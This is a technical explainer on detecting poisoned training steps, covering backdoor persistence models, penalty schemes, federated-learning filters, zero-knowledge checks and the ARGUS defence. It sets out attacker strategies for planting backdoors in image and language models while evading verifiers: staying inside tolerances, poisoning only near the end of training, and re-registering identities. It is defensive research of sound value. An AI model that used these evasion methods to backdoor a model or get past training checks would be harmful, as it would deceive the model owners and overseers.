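The detection rate d depends on the kind and strength of the tampering, and d(x) is its value for a deviation of strength x. When x is zero, the step is honest and d(0) equals the false rejection rate a. For a given kind of tampering that the check can measure, d(x) generally stays low while the deviation is well within the tolerance, rises near the limit, and approaches 1 far beyond it.

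An average over random tampering can therefore mislead, because an attacker who knows the tolerance will choose a point where d is low. A more useful test, which Su and colleagues ran, is to find the strongest tampering that still passes and measure its effect on the model.

Repeating a check can help near the edge of the tolerance if each replay has an independent error. In the bell-curve example with a tolerance of 3, one check catches a shift of 2 only 16% of the time, but at least one of ten checks catches it 82% of the time. But ten checks also reject an honest step 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.27% for one check.

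Repeating a check does not help when it misses an attack systematically. The edit to the cheque reader's corner-pixel weights leaves no difference in the gradients, so ten replays would all wrongly accept it. A larger committee would protect better against dishonest members, but it would still miss the edit if every member used the same test. The attack on Qwen3-4B with 2,000-step intervals likewise flipped all 100 inputs, even though every manipulated interval had to pass the distance check.

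## How missed detections weaken a backdoor defence

A model can sometimes recover from a poisoned step that the verifier missed. Networks tend to lose abilities they are no longer trained on, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and a backdoor can likewise fade during later clean training. Seddik and colleagues try to use this as a defence in their work on community training. If forgetting repairs most of the damage, an owner might need only occasional checks and could perhaps tolerate a verifier that makes mistakes.

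Suppose the bank gives its 6,000 steps to a pool of 100 trainers instead of one company. For each step, the bank picks a trainer at random, who updates the model and passes it on. Some trainers are malicious and work together, poisoning every batch they get. Honest trainers' steps gradually erode the backdoor, which Seddik and colleagues call absorption. The verifier has an audit rate v and a detection rate d, as before. Once the verifier catches a trainer, the bank picks that trainer less often.

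### The backdoor as a chain of states

The outcome depends partly on two properties of the backdoor. The injection length τ is the number of poisoned steps needed to make it work, and the persistence π is the number of consecutive clean steps it then survives. Seddik and colleagues count a backdoor as working, or live, while its attack success rate is at least 50%. For a small image classifier, they put τ at 2 steps and π at 27 steps.

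They model the contest as a Markov chain, a set of states in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. With τ = 2 and π = 27 there are 30 states. The attackers are still building the backdoor in two of them, and the backdoor is live in the other 28. Once it is live, each clean step brings the model one state closer to losing it. The backdoor stops working at the 28th clean step in a row, but a poisoned step before then restarts the count.

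If a step is poisoned with probability p and clean with probability q = 1 − p, a live backdoor lasts on average

μ = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p q^(π+1))

steps. With π = 27, that is about 181 steps when 10% of the trainers are malicious. When half of them are, it is about 537 million steps, so honest trainers have no realistic chance of removing the backdoor on their own.

Under the model's assumptions, a faded backdoor is only just below the threshold, so one more poisoned step is enough to make it work again.

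### Best and worst cases for the attackers

Clean steps may or may not undo the attackers' progress while they are still building the backdoor, so Seddik and colleagues calculate both extremes:

- **Best case for the attackers:** clean steps leave their progress intact. Building the backdoor takes τ/p steps on average, and reviving it takes 1/p.
- **Worst case for the attackers:** one clean step wipes out all their progress, so they need τ poisoned steps in a row. Building the backdoor takes (1 − p^τ)/(q p^τ) steps on average, and reviving it takes 1/p^τ.

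If reviving the backdoor takes R steps on average, the backdoor is live for a share μ/(μ + R) of a long run.

The paper's table of worked examples confusingly lists the time to build the backdoor under the symbol for the time to revive it. In one example, half the trainers are malicious, τ is 10 and π is 5. The table gives 20 steps for the attackers' best case and 126 for μ. Its printed result, that the backdoor is live 98.4% of the time, is correct, because reviving the backdoor takes two steps and the fraction is therefore 126/128. Using the listed 20 steps would give 126/146, or 86%.

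In the attackers' best case, the formula for the live share reduces to

1 − (1 − p)^(π+1)

This is the chance that at least one of the last π + 1 steps was poisoned. The injection length no longer appears in the expression because the attackers need to build the backdoor only once.

### How persistence multiplies misses

Audits reduce the chance that a poisoned step enters the model from p to

p′ = p(1 − vd)

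The next table applies this to a pool where half the trainers are malicious, with τ = 2 and π = 27. The bank checks every step but imposes no penalties. Seddik and colleagues do not report this case, but the figures follow directly from their formulas.

| Detection rate d | Share of steps that are poisoned and accepted (p′) | Time live, attackers' best case | Time live, attackers' worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
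| 90% | 5% | 76% | 14% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 13% | 0.08% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 1.4% | Under 0.001% |

If a verifier catches nine in ten poisoned steps, the backdoor is still live three quarters of the time in the attackers' best case. Each miss keeps the backdoor live for another 28 steps, so when misses are rare, the share of time it is live is roughly 28 times p′. To keep that share below 1%, the verifier would need to catch about 99.93% of poisoned steps.

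With an audit rate of 10% and d at 90%, p′ falls only from 50% to 45.5%. The backdoor is live almost all the time in both cases, so the defence depends on penalties at this audit rate.

The formula for p′ also counts every rejected step as a clean one. That is reasonable if the bank replaces the rejected step with an honest one. If the bank only discards it, the model gets no clean training in its place and the backdoor doesn't fade. The live share in the attackers' best case then rises from 76% to 93% at d = 90%, and from 13% to 24% at d = 99%.

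### Injection and persistence in language models

Experiments on language models support the attackers' best case. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and inserted a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given amount of poison per batch, the model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned examples at each spacing, so the clean steps in between did not undo the attackers' progress.

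Souly and colleagues also trained three Pythia checkpoints on fully poisoned batches. The checkpoints came from a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and 1,000 steps before the end. Four batches were enough to inject the backdoor with a high attack success rate at each checkpoint.

After five poisoned batches at the last checkpoint, the backdoor's attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. In other runs, one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 clean steps. A single number π may therefore be too simple to describe persistence.

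If a backdoor did survive 1,000 clean steps, the results would be much worse than those in the table above. With half the trainers malicious and every step checked, the backdoor could, in the attackers' best case, be live 99% of the time at a detection rate of d = 99%, and 39% of the time at d = 99.9%. Keeping that share below 1% would require a detection rate of about 99.998%.

Attackers can influence how well a backdoor persists by their choice of method. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning almost completely removed plain BadNets backdoors, the kind Seddik and colleagues used to measure π, while some other kinds lasted better. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, an attacker who controlled only one section of a model planted a backdoor that still worked in 60% of cases after safety training.

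### Penalties and how fast they work

To make up for the weakness of sparse audits, Seddik and colleagues give each trainer a trust score. A trainer's chance of being picked is proportional to its score. When the verifier catches trainer i, the owner cuts that trainer's score Wᵢ by a fraction S:

Wᵢ → (1 − S)Wᵢ

Malicious trainers therefore get fewer and fewer steps. Seddik and colleagues conclude that in an endless run, these trainers' share of the total trust and the chance of a live backdoor both tend to zero.

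This limit is the same for any constant d above zero, whether the verifier misses 1% of poisoned steps or 99%. The value of d affects only the speed of convergence, but a real job ends after finitely many steps, so that speed determines whether the defence works in time.

A simple approximation shows how much the speed can vary. It treats the scores as falling smoothly and assumes that all malicious trainers have equal scores. Suppose the pool has m malicious trainers and m honest ones, and let x be the ratio of malicious to honest trust. Lowering x from 1 to a chosen value takes about

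(m / vdS) × (1/x − 1 + ln(1/x))

steps. With m = 50, v = 10%, d = 90% and S = 20%, the first factor is about 2,780. Reducing the malicious share from 50% to 10% means reducing x to 1/9, which makes the second factor 10.2. The result is about 28,000 steps. Each of the 50 malicious trainers has to be caught about ten times, and catches become rarer as their scores fall. Getting from 10% down to 1% would take roughly another 257,000 steps.

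If each catch instead cut the scores of all 50 malicious trainers, the factor m would disappear and the first stage would take about 570 steps. Expelling a trainer after a single catch instead would take about 1,700 steps.

| Penalty for each catch | Steps until the malicious share is 10% | Chance of a live backdoor after 1,000 steps | Chance of a live backdoor after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
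| Cut the caught trainer's score by 20% | 28,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99% |
| Cut every malicious trainer's score by 20% | 570 | 16% to 78% | 0.1% to 13% |
| Expel the caught trainer | 1,700 | Over 99% | Almost 0% |

Ranges in the table run from the attackers' worst case to their best case. Under the first rule, malicious trainers would still be receiving about 30% of the steps at the end of the bank's 6,000-step job, and the backdoor would almost certainly be active.

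The group-wide cut is much faster, but the bank could apply it only if it knew which trainers were working together. If it knew that, it could exclude them all at once.

### When honest trainers fail checks

The theorem also assumes that the verifier never rejects an honest step. If it does so at a rate a, honest trainers lose trust too. They lose it more slowly, but as malicious trainers' scores fall, the bank picks honest trainers more often and so checks them more often. The two groups' scores end up in a fixed ratio, with a malicious trainer's score at a/d times an honest one's. If a fraction f of the trainers is malicious, their share of the steps tends to

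fa / (fa + (1 − f)d)

With half the trainers malicious, a detection rate d of 90% and a false rejection rate a of 1%, the limit is about 1.1%. But because the backdoor persists, at an audit rate of 10% it would still be live about 25% of the time in the attackers' best case. A false rejection rate of 0.1% would lower this to about 3%. When false rejections occur, the detection rate therefore affects both the limit and how quickly the process reaches it.

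Expelling trainers after one catch avoids this permanent remainder, but it also expels some honest trainers. In a run of 10,000 steps with the same settings and a = 1%, the bank would wrongly expel about nine of its 50 honest trainers.

### Testing the defence on an image classifier

Seddik and colleagues tested the defence on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using the CIFAR-10 photographs and 100 simulated trainers. The malicious trainers poisoned 30% of each of their batches by adding a three-by-three-pixel patch to pictures of dogs and labelling the pictures as birds. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

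The attack success rate was 99.8% when one trainer did all the work unchecked, and 99.5% when 100 trainers, half of them malicious, shared it. Auditing 10% of the steps, with S set at 20%, cut the rate to 7.2% and added 2.76% to the running time. Accuracy on clean images was about 80% in all three arrangements.

The published penalty rule, which cuts only the caught trainer's score, does not explain the fall in attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.2%. By the approximation above, malicious trainers would still receive about 23% of the steps after 10,000 steps, and the backdoor would be live more than 99% of the time even in the attackers' worst case. Cutting the whole group's scores fits the result much better, with a live share between 0.1% and 13%. The comparison is rough, because the attack success rate is based on misclassified images and the live share is based on steps.

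With the same audit settings but only 1,000 steps, the attack success rate was still near its maximum when half the pool was malicious. Both results would make sense if the simulation expelled trainers once they were caught, since that would leave the backdoor intact after 1,000 steps but remove it well before 10,000. The simulation may have given the whole malicious group a single score, or it may have used a harsher penalty than the formula describes. An owner who applies the formula as written should not expect an attack success rate as low as 7.2%.

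### Where the detection rate of 90% comes from

The experiment simulated detection by counting each audited poisoned step as caught with a probability of 90%, without running a verifier on any training steps. Seddik and colleagues attribute this rate to Proof-of-Training-Steps, their earlier method, which re-trains only a model's last layers. They say it detects 90% of tampered steps with 30% of the work of training.

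The earlier paper supports the saving in work, but Seddik and colleagues reported no detection rate in it, so the 90% figure is an assumption.

It may be optimistic. The earlier tests used language models, and the check that needs the least computation compares a layer that ResNet-18 does not have. With Llama, that check showed a clear shift only at 50% poison, but the attackers in the ResNet-18 simulation used 30%.

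In the Markov model, a lower d slows the penalties. If d were 30%, each stage would take three times as long, so the published rule would need about 85,000 steps to bring the malicious share down to 10%. The model includes no remedy for an attack that the verifier cannot detect at all.

### Attacks that the verifier always misses

A constant d implies that every poisoned step runs the same risk, but attackers can choose tampering that the verifier is likely to miss.

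Suppose the verifier catches 45 of the 50 malicious trainers every time it checks them, and never catches the other five because they use a different attack. The detection rate still averages 90%. The penalties gradually reduce the trust of the 45, but the five keep all of theirs, so their share of the steps rises from 5% towards 5/55, or 9.1%. In the long run the backdoor would be live 93% of the time in the attackers' best case and 55% in their worst.

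Proof-of-Training-Steps does not detect hand edits to a model's early layers. If all 50 malicious trainers used such edits, none would lose trust and the defence would have no effect, however often the bank checked.

A trainer can also poison fewer examples per batch, which is harder to detect but may require more steps to build the backdoor (a larger τ). In the attackers' best case, a larger τ delays the start of the attack but does not change how often the backdoor is active afterwards, as long as one weakly poisoned step can still revive it.

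### Attackers who know when training ends

Seddik and colleagues assume that the attackers don't know which step will be the last. The assumption would matter little without penalties, because the attackers could poison every step they got. But if there are penalties, an attacker who knows when training will end can work honestly, keep a perfect record, and start poisoning only shortly before the end.

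If the 50 malicious trainers waited until the last 28 steps, they would still be picked half the time. With 10% audits and d at 90%, the finished model would contain a live backdoor more than 99% of the time, even in the attackers' worst case. The verifier would have about a 72% chance of catching at least one of them during those steps, but the penalty would have no effect because it only changes who gets picked in later steps, and none would remain.

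Participants in open training runs can often estimate the end date. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B towards a target number of tokens and lowered the learning rate as the run progressed. Each participant ran the optimiser on its own machines, so it had to know the current learning rate. When too few participants joined, the organisers lengthened the run by holding the rate steady for 13,500 steps, which would have made a precise forecast wrong. The run ended with a separate phase on higher-quality data, which was a clear sign that it was nearly over. Avraham and colleagues ran their training job with a public dashboard. The job typically processed 170,000 tokens per second, so anyone who knew the target of 500 billion tokens could have worked out that the run would last at least 34 days.

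Both projects combined updates from many participants instead of giving each step to one trainer, so the Markov model does not describe them directly. An attacker still has the same incentive to wait, and Souly and colleagues' late checkpoint shows that a few poisoned batches near the end of training can be enough to implant a backdoor.

If persistence is low, the bank can defend against last-minute attacks by running the final 28 steps itself or giving them to a trainer it fully trusts. Under the model's rules, the backdoor will then stop working. Checking those steps with a 90% verifier would be a poor substitute, since the backdoor would still work 76% of the time in the attackers' best case. For a language model whose backdoors last 1,000 steps or more, this trusted final stage would have to be much longer, and an owner who joined a pool for lack of hardware may be unable to run it.

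### Fresh identities

Penalties also work only if trainers keep the same identity. If a caught trainer can leave and return under a new name with a full trust score, the malicious share stays at 50%. The bank is then in the same position as with 10% audits and no penalties, and the backdoor is live almost all the time.

One person may also register many identities from the start, in what is called a Sybil attack. Lidin and colleagues used blockchain identities to count at least 70 participants in their open run. They note that an identity can change owner, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

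An owner can make new identities less useful by putting newcomers on probation. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), a newcomer cannot combine other participants' gradients or check their work until randomly chosen participants have approved a certain number of its gradients. When about 20% of the participants were malicious, a probation of 1% of the training time was enough. The protocol also limits newcomers on probation to half the number of trusted participants. Probation forces an attacker to do real computation for each new identity, but an attacker willing to do honest work for that long will pass.

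The owner could instead verify participants' identities. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests a system that admits only participants with an approved credential. The system rejected every Sybil identity, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack. However, the system did not protect against attackers who held a valid credential.

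## Filtering poisoned updates in federated learning with an imperfect check

In federated learning, many participants train one model together, each on data that it keeps private. Suppose several banks want a shared model that reads cheques but cannot show each other their customers' cheques. In each round, a server sends every bank the current model, each bank computes an update on its own cheque images, and the server averages the updates and applies the result. Decentralised learning has no server, and each participant averages its model with those of a few neighbours.

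A verifier in this setting cannot compare a batch with a trusted copy of the data, because only the participant has it. The verifier can check that an update has an allowed form, for example that it is not too large. It can also check that the update follows from data the participant committed to beforehand. But a dishonest bank can pass the second check with images whose corner pixel it has brightened, as long as it commits to those images and trains on them correctly.

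### How much poison a filter leaves

The server can discard every update that fails a check and average the rest. Let f be the malicious share of the updates before filtering. A malicious update survives with probability 1 − vd and an honest one with probability 1 − va, so the malicious share of the surviving updates is

f′ = f(1 − vd) / [f(1 − vd) + (1 − f)(1 − va)]

Suppose 300 of 1,000 updates are malicious, and the check rejects 90% of the malicious updates it examines (d) and 2% of the honest ones (a). If the server checks every update, 30 malicious and 686 honest ones remain, so the malicious share f′ is 4.2%. If it checks only a tenth of them, 273 malicious and about 699 honest ones remain, and f′ is 28%. At that audit rate, f′ would still be 28% even if the check made no errors.

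Sparse checks work better if the server expels anyone who fails one. With the same figures, if attackers poison every round, the malicious share of participants falls below 1% after about 41 rounds. By then the server has also wrongly expelled about 8% of the honest participants, and the attackers have had all those rounds to plant a backdoor. As in turn-taking training with penalties, attackers could also behave well until near the end and only then poison their updates.

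The formula counts updates, so it measures the attackers' influence only if all updates carry equal weight. In a model replacement attack, one participant multiplies its update by roughly the number of participants. This cancels the division in the average and can replace the shared model with the attacker's own.

### Averages that resist extreme updates

Robust averaging limits the damage from such updates. Suppose seven banks propose changes to one weight. Five honest banks propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two malicious banks each propose 100. The mean is 29.3, but the median is 1.1. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values also gives 1.1.

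The breakdown point of an averaging rule is the smallest share of malicious values that lets attackers move the result as far as they like. A mean fails with one malicious value, a median fails only when about half the values are malicious, and a trimmed mean fails when there are more malicious values than it drops at each end.

Other rules judge whole updates. Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Bulyan combines Krum with a step similar to trimming. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists limits for these rules under which Krum tolerates up to 48 malicious participants out of 100 and Bulyan up to 24. In the example above, checking a tenth of the updates would leave too many malicious ones for Bulyan, while checking all of them would bring the share well within its limit.

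Attackers still have some influence below the breakdown point. If the two malicious banks propose 1.2 instead of 100, the median is again 1.1, although the honest banks' own median is 1.0. Attackers using the "A Little Is Enough" attack exploit this by calculating, from the spread of honest updates, how far they can shift each weight without standing out.

### Why a small share can still plant a backdoor

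Training stays stable if honest updates outweigh malicious ones wherever the two conflict, but a backdoor need not conflict with honest training. In the cheque reader, honest updates do not change the weights attached to the dark corner pixel. With plain averaging and a malicious share of 4.2%, those weights move 4.2% as fast as they would if the attackers trained alone, and nothing reverses the change. About 24 rounds therefore change them as much as one round with only attackers.

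A median would block this change, because most banks propose zero, but a backdoor can also use weights that ordinary images affect. The Neurotoxin attack makes backdoors last longer by changing mainly the weights that honest participants rarely update.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, measured how far a single attacker can spread a backdoor through a decentralised network of 16 participants. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and counted only images that the model classified correctly without the trigger. The attack succeeded on about 60% of these images, averaged across the honest participants' models. The rate was 55% when honest participants rejected half of the attacker's updates, and 34% when they rejected three quarters.

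In that last case, only about 1.6% of accepted updates were malicious, but this figure understates the attacker's influence on its three neighbours. Each neighbour averages four models, including its own, so the attacker's model gets a quarter of the weight whenever the neighbour accepts it.

### How filters fare against tuned attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets backdoor had an average attack success rate of 74.2% across the defences. Accuracy averaged 69.7%, compared with 71.2% without an attack, so monitoring accuracy alone would give little sign of the backdoor.

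The next table gives the average success rate of seven data-poisoning attacks on handwritten digits, with one training step per round. FLAME, in the last row, groups updates by direction, shrinks large ones and adds noise.

| Defence | Participants have similar data | Participants have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Limit on the size of updates | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 74.7% | 58.4% |
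| Median | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| Krum | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Bulyan | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| FLAME | 11.8% | 30.3% |

The four strongest defences in the table all did worse when participants had different data. Honest updates then differ more from each other, which makes poisoned updates harder to detect. A wide tolerance in a replay check similarly makes poisoning harder to detect.

The Min-Max attack uses that room by making an update as harmful as possible while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. It reduced average accuracy on the digits from 96.9% to 87.2% when participants had similar data, and from 93.7% to 27.6% when their data differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no existing defence is robust when participants' data differ.

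*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who alternate between honest and poisoned rounds to earn trust. The share of poisoned updates then changes from round to round, so a filter with a fixed threshold accepts more poisoned updates and rejects more honest ones. The paper's filter compares updates with those of a few participants the server knows to be honest, so a server without such participants cannot use it.

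### Proving that a hidden update is valid

Updates can reveal private data, so many systems use secure aggregation, which masks each update and shows the server only the sum. This also prevents the server from inspecting updates for poison. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, an early solution published at a conference in 2022, let participants check each other's hidden updates:

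1. Each participant splits its update into pieces and gives one to every other participant. A few pieces reveal nothing, but a large enough group of them determines the update.
2. The participant also distributes a zero-knowledge proof that the update passes a public test.
3. The others check their pieces of the proof and report to the server, which uses an error-correcting code to recover the right verdict even if some of them lie.
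4. The participants add up their pieces of the valid updates, and the server learns only the total.

This works if fewer than a third of the participants are malicious. In the tests, an invalid update had roughly a 1 in a trillion chance of passing. With 100 participants, a round of training on digits took 2.4 seconds, but only after the researchers had compressed each update to 1,000 numbers. For a network with 273,000 weights, they compressed each update to 10,000 numbers. A round then took 20.5 seconds, and accuracy fell by about 7%.

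The public test could limit an update's size, or how far its direction differs from that of the last shared update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the total can include valid updates from malicious participants. The detection rate d is therefore almost 1 for updates that break the rule and zero for poisoned updates that obey it, and the attacker chooses which kind to send. In the benchmark, limiting the size of updates protected against data poisoning no better than a plain mean.

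Later systems mostly make such proofs more efficient or change the test. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three rounds of messages however many participants there are, while an earlier system with the same protection needed 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 participants. Malicious participants can affect the sum only by submitting false values within the permitted size, but a small poisoned update can still pass.

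*SLVR* (2025) adds an accuracy test that measures how each update changes the model's performance on other participants' validation data, without revealing the update or the data. This should catch updates that damage the model, but it could miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), participants prove how closely their update's direction matches that of the shared model. The paper describes the method as inherently resistant to model poisoning, which is too strong, because an update can improve digit recognition and plant a backdoor at the same time.

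The server may also cheat, for example by leaving out honest updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) make the server prove that it applied the filter and averaged the remaining updates correctly. Medians and Krum require sorting and many comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove, so the paper's filter compares each update's direction with that of the sum and applies a threshold.

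The proof took minutes, and attacks reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average. The proof also hides which updates the server rejected, which makes it harder for attackers to learn the filter's threshold. However, it shows only that the server ran the filter, so a poisoned update that the filter misses is still averaged into the model.

### Replaying a step without seeing the data

A replay check can establish more than an update's form. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has participants commit to their data and gradients, and several verifiers then replay randomly chosen steps inside a secure multi-party computation. Each verifier holds a piece of the data that reveals nothing by itself, and they calculate the result together. The secure computation's arithmetic differs from a GPU's, so the verifiers accept small differences. They compare the differences at several percentiles, as OVIG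 does, and also limit the largest one.

When the researchers checked every tested step, no attack succeeded, including one designed to stay just inside the tolerance, and the verifiers rejected no honest work. Replaying every step is slow, so Su and colleagues propose checking a sample. For a small image classifier with five participants, a 1% audit rate made verification and averaging about 99 times faster.

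At that rate, filtering reduces a malicious share of 30% only to 29.8%, even with perfect checks. A participant who poisons every round has a 37% chance of going uncaught for 100 rounds. The protection therefore comes mainly from the deposit that participants lose if they are caught. The paper also states that the method does not address poisoned local data.

### Random recomputation by other participants

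If the data is public, the participants can check each other directly. In the protocol from *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, everyone publishes hashes of their gradients before each round of averaging. A joint random draw then picks one or more validators, each of whom recomputes another participant's gradient instead of doing their own training step. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans the accused if the accusation is true, or the accuser if it is false.

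The averaging rule limits how far a single update can pull the result, so an attacker must cheat repeatedly to do much damage, and each attempt risks a ban. In an experiment with 16 participants, seven of them malicious, the group had usually banned all seven within 150 steps of their first attack. One validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. Two validators use an eighth of the group's computing power.

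A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose there is one validator per step, malicious validators never accuse anyone, and attackers cheat at every step. Honest validators then catch the first attacker after about four steps on average, and the last after about 37. The last one takes longest to find because by then most checks fall on honest participants.

None of the tested attacks was a backdoor with a trigger. A backdoor that needs only a few poisoned steps might already work before the bans take effect, and the defence would then depend on clean training to remove it. The protocol also compares hashes, so an honest participant whose hardware rounds differently could fail a check. The banks could not use the protocol for private cheques.

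### Comparing suspected triggers

Most of these designs assume that at least one check is perfect. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* allows for dishonest validators but assumes that honest ones make no mistakes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, assume that honest updates always satisfy the rule. In *ZORRO* (2025), participants prove that they ran a backdoor defence, and the security argument assumes that nobody can forge that proof. Su and colleagues measured both kinds of error but found neither in their tests. Biswas and colleagues include both error rates in the theory behind their defence, ARGUS.

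ARGUS is designed for image classifiers in decentralised networks. When a participant receives a neighbour's model, it searches for a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong label to many images. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found a similar patch. It rejects the model if enough of them did (one, in the standard setting).

Neighbours need to compare the patches they recover because a model trained mostly on one kind of image may favour that label without containing a backdoor. In that case they recover unrelated, random-looking patches, whereas they tend to find the same patch if the model does contain a backdoor. In the test with the most varied data, participants who judged models individually and rejected every suspicious one discarded over 80% of updates. Comparing patches reduced this to 14%.

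On CIFAR-10, ARGUS rejected 80.0% of malicious updates (d) and 1.1% of honest ones (a). With two attackers among 16 participants, the formula gives a malicious share of 2.8% after filtering, down from 12.5%. To remove attackers altogether, ARGUS has each participant stop using a neighbour's updates after two rejections in a row, and exclude that neighbour permanently after one more rejection in the next three rounds. If errors are independent from round to round, the chance of having excluded a given honest neighbour after 50 rounds is at most 0.02%, and the chance of not having excluded a given attacker is below 0.01%.

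Biswas and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the participants first exclude all attackers and then train almost as fast as an ordinary decentralised network. False rejections slow training because they act like broken links between participants. The proof assumes that error rates are constant and that the damage attackers cause before they are excluded is bounded.

The theorem guarantees that the gradient of the ordinary training loss becomes small, but a model with a backdoor can also have a small gradient. In the experiment with one attacker and no defence, the attack success rate fell by only 30 percentage points in the 80 rounds after the attacker stopped. Evidence that ARGUS keeps backdoors out therefore has to come from experiments. The next table compares ARGUS with a perfect oracle that knows who the attackers are, and with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several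 updates. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the attack success rate.

| Dataset | No defence | Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Perfect oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very different data | 35.3% / 78.0% | 41.5% / 17.8% | 45.6% / 6.9% | 48.4% / 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately different data | 43.2% / 72.4% | 47.4% / 15.1% | 53.3% / 1.7% | 54.7% / 0.1% |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 69.4% / 99.8% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 72.8% / 0.0% | 73.5% / 0.0% |
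| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 28.3% / 46.9% | 37.3% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 0.0% | 48.2% / 0.0% |

ARGUS's accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the oracle's on every dataset. It blocked backdoors better than Multi-Krum only on CIFAR-10, where honest and malicious updates were harder to tell apart.

The result depends on how similar two patches must be to count as a match. Biswas and colleagues set this threshold at 0.42 for CIFAR-10, on a scale where identical patches score 1, and the attack success rate was 2.9% in one run. Raising the threshold to 0.72 increased that rate to 47.7%, while lowering it to 0.27 made participants reject nearly three times as many updates and reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points.

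ARGUS also needs enough honest witnesses. In a ring where two attackers were adjacent, each had only one honest neighbour, and no other honest participant could confirm what that neighbour found. The attack success rate for those two neighbours was 48.5%, compared with an average of 5.7% for the other honest participants. When half of a fully connected group of eight was malicious, ARGUS required three confirmations to stop attackers from framing honest participants. It then detected only 16.4% of malicious updates, and the attack success rate was 26%.

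When attackers moved the patch every round, the attack success rate was only 1.7%. But the search looks for small patches added to an image, so it does not cover backdoors triggered by a natural feature, such as the colour of a car.
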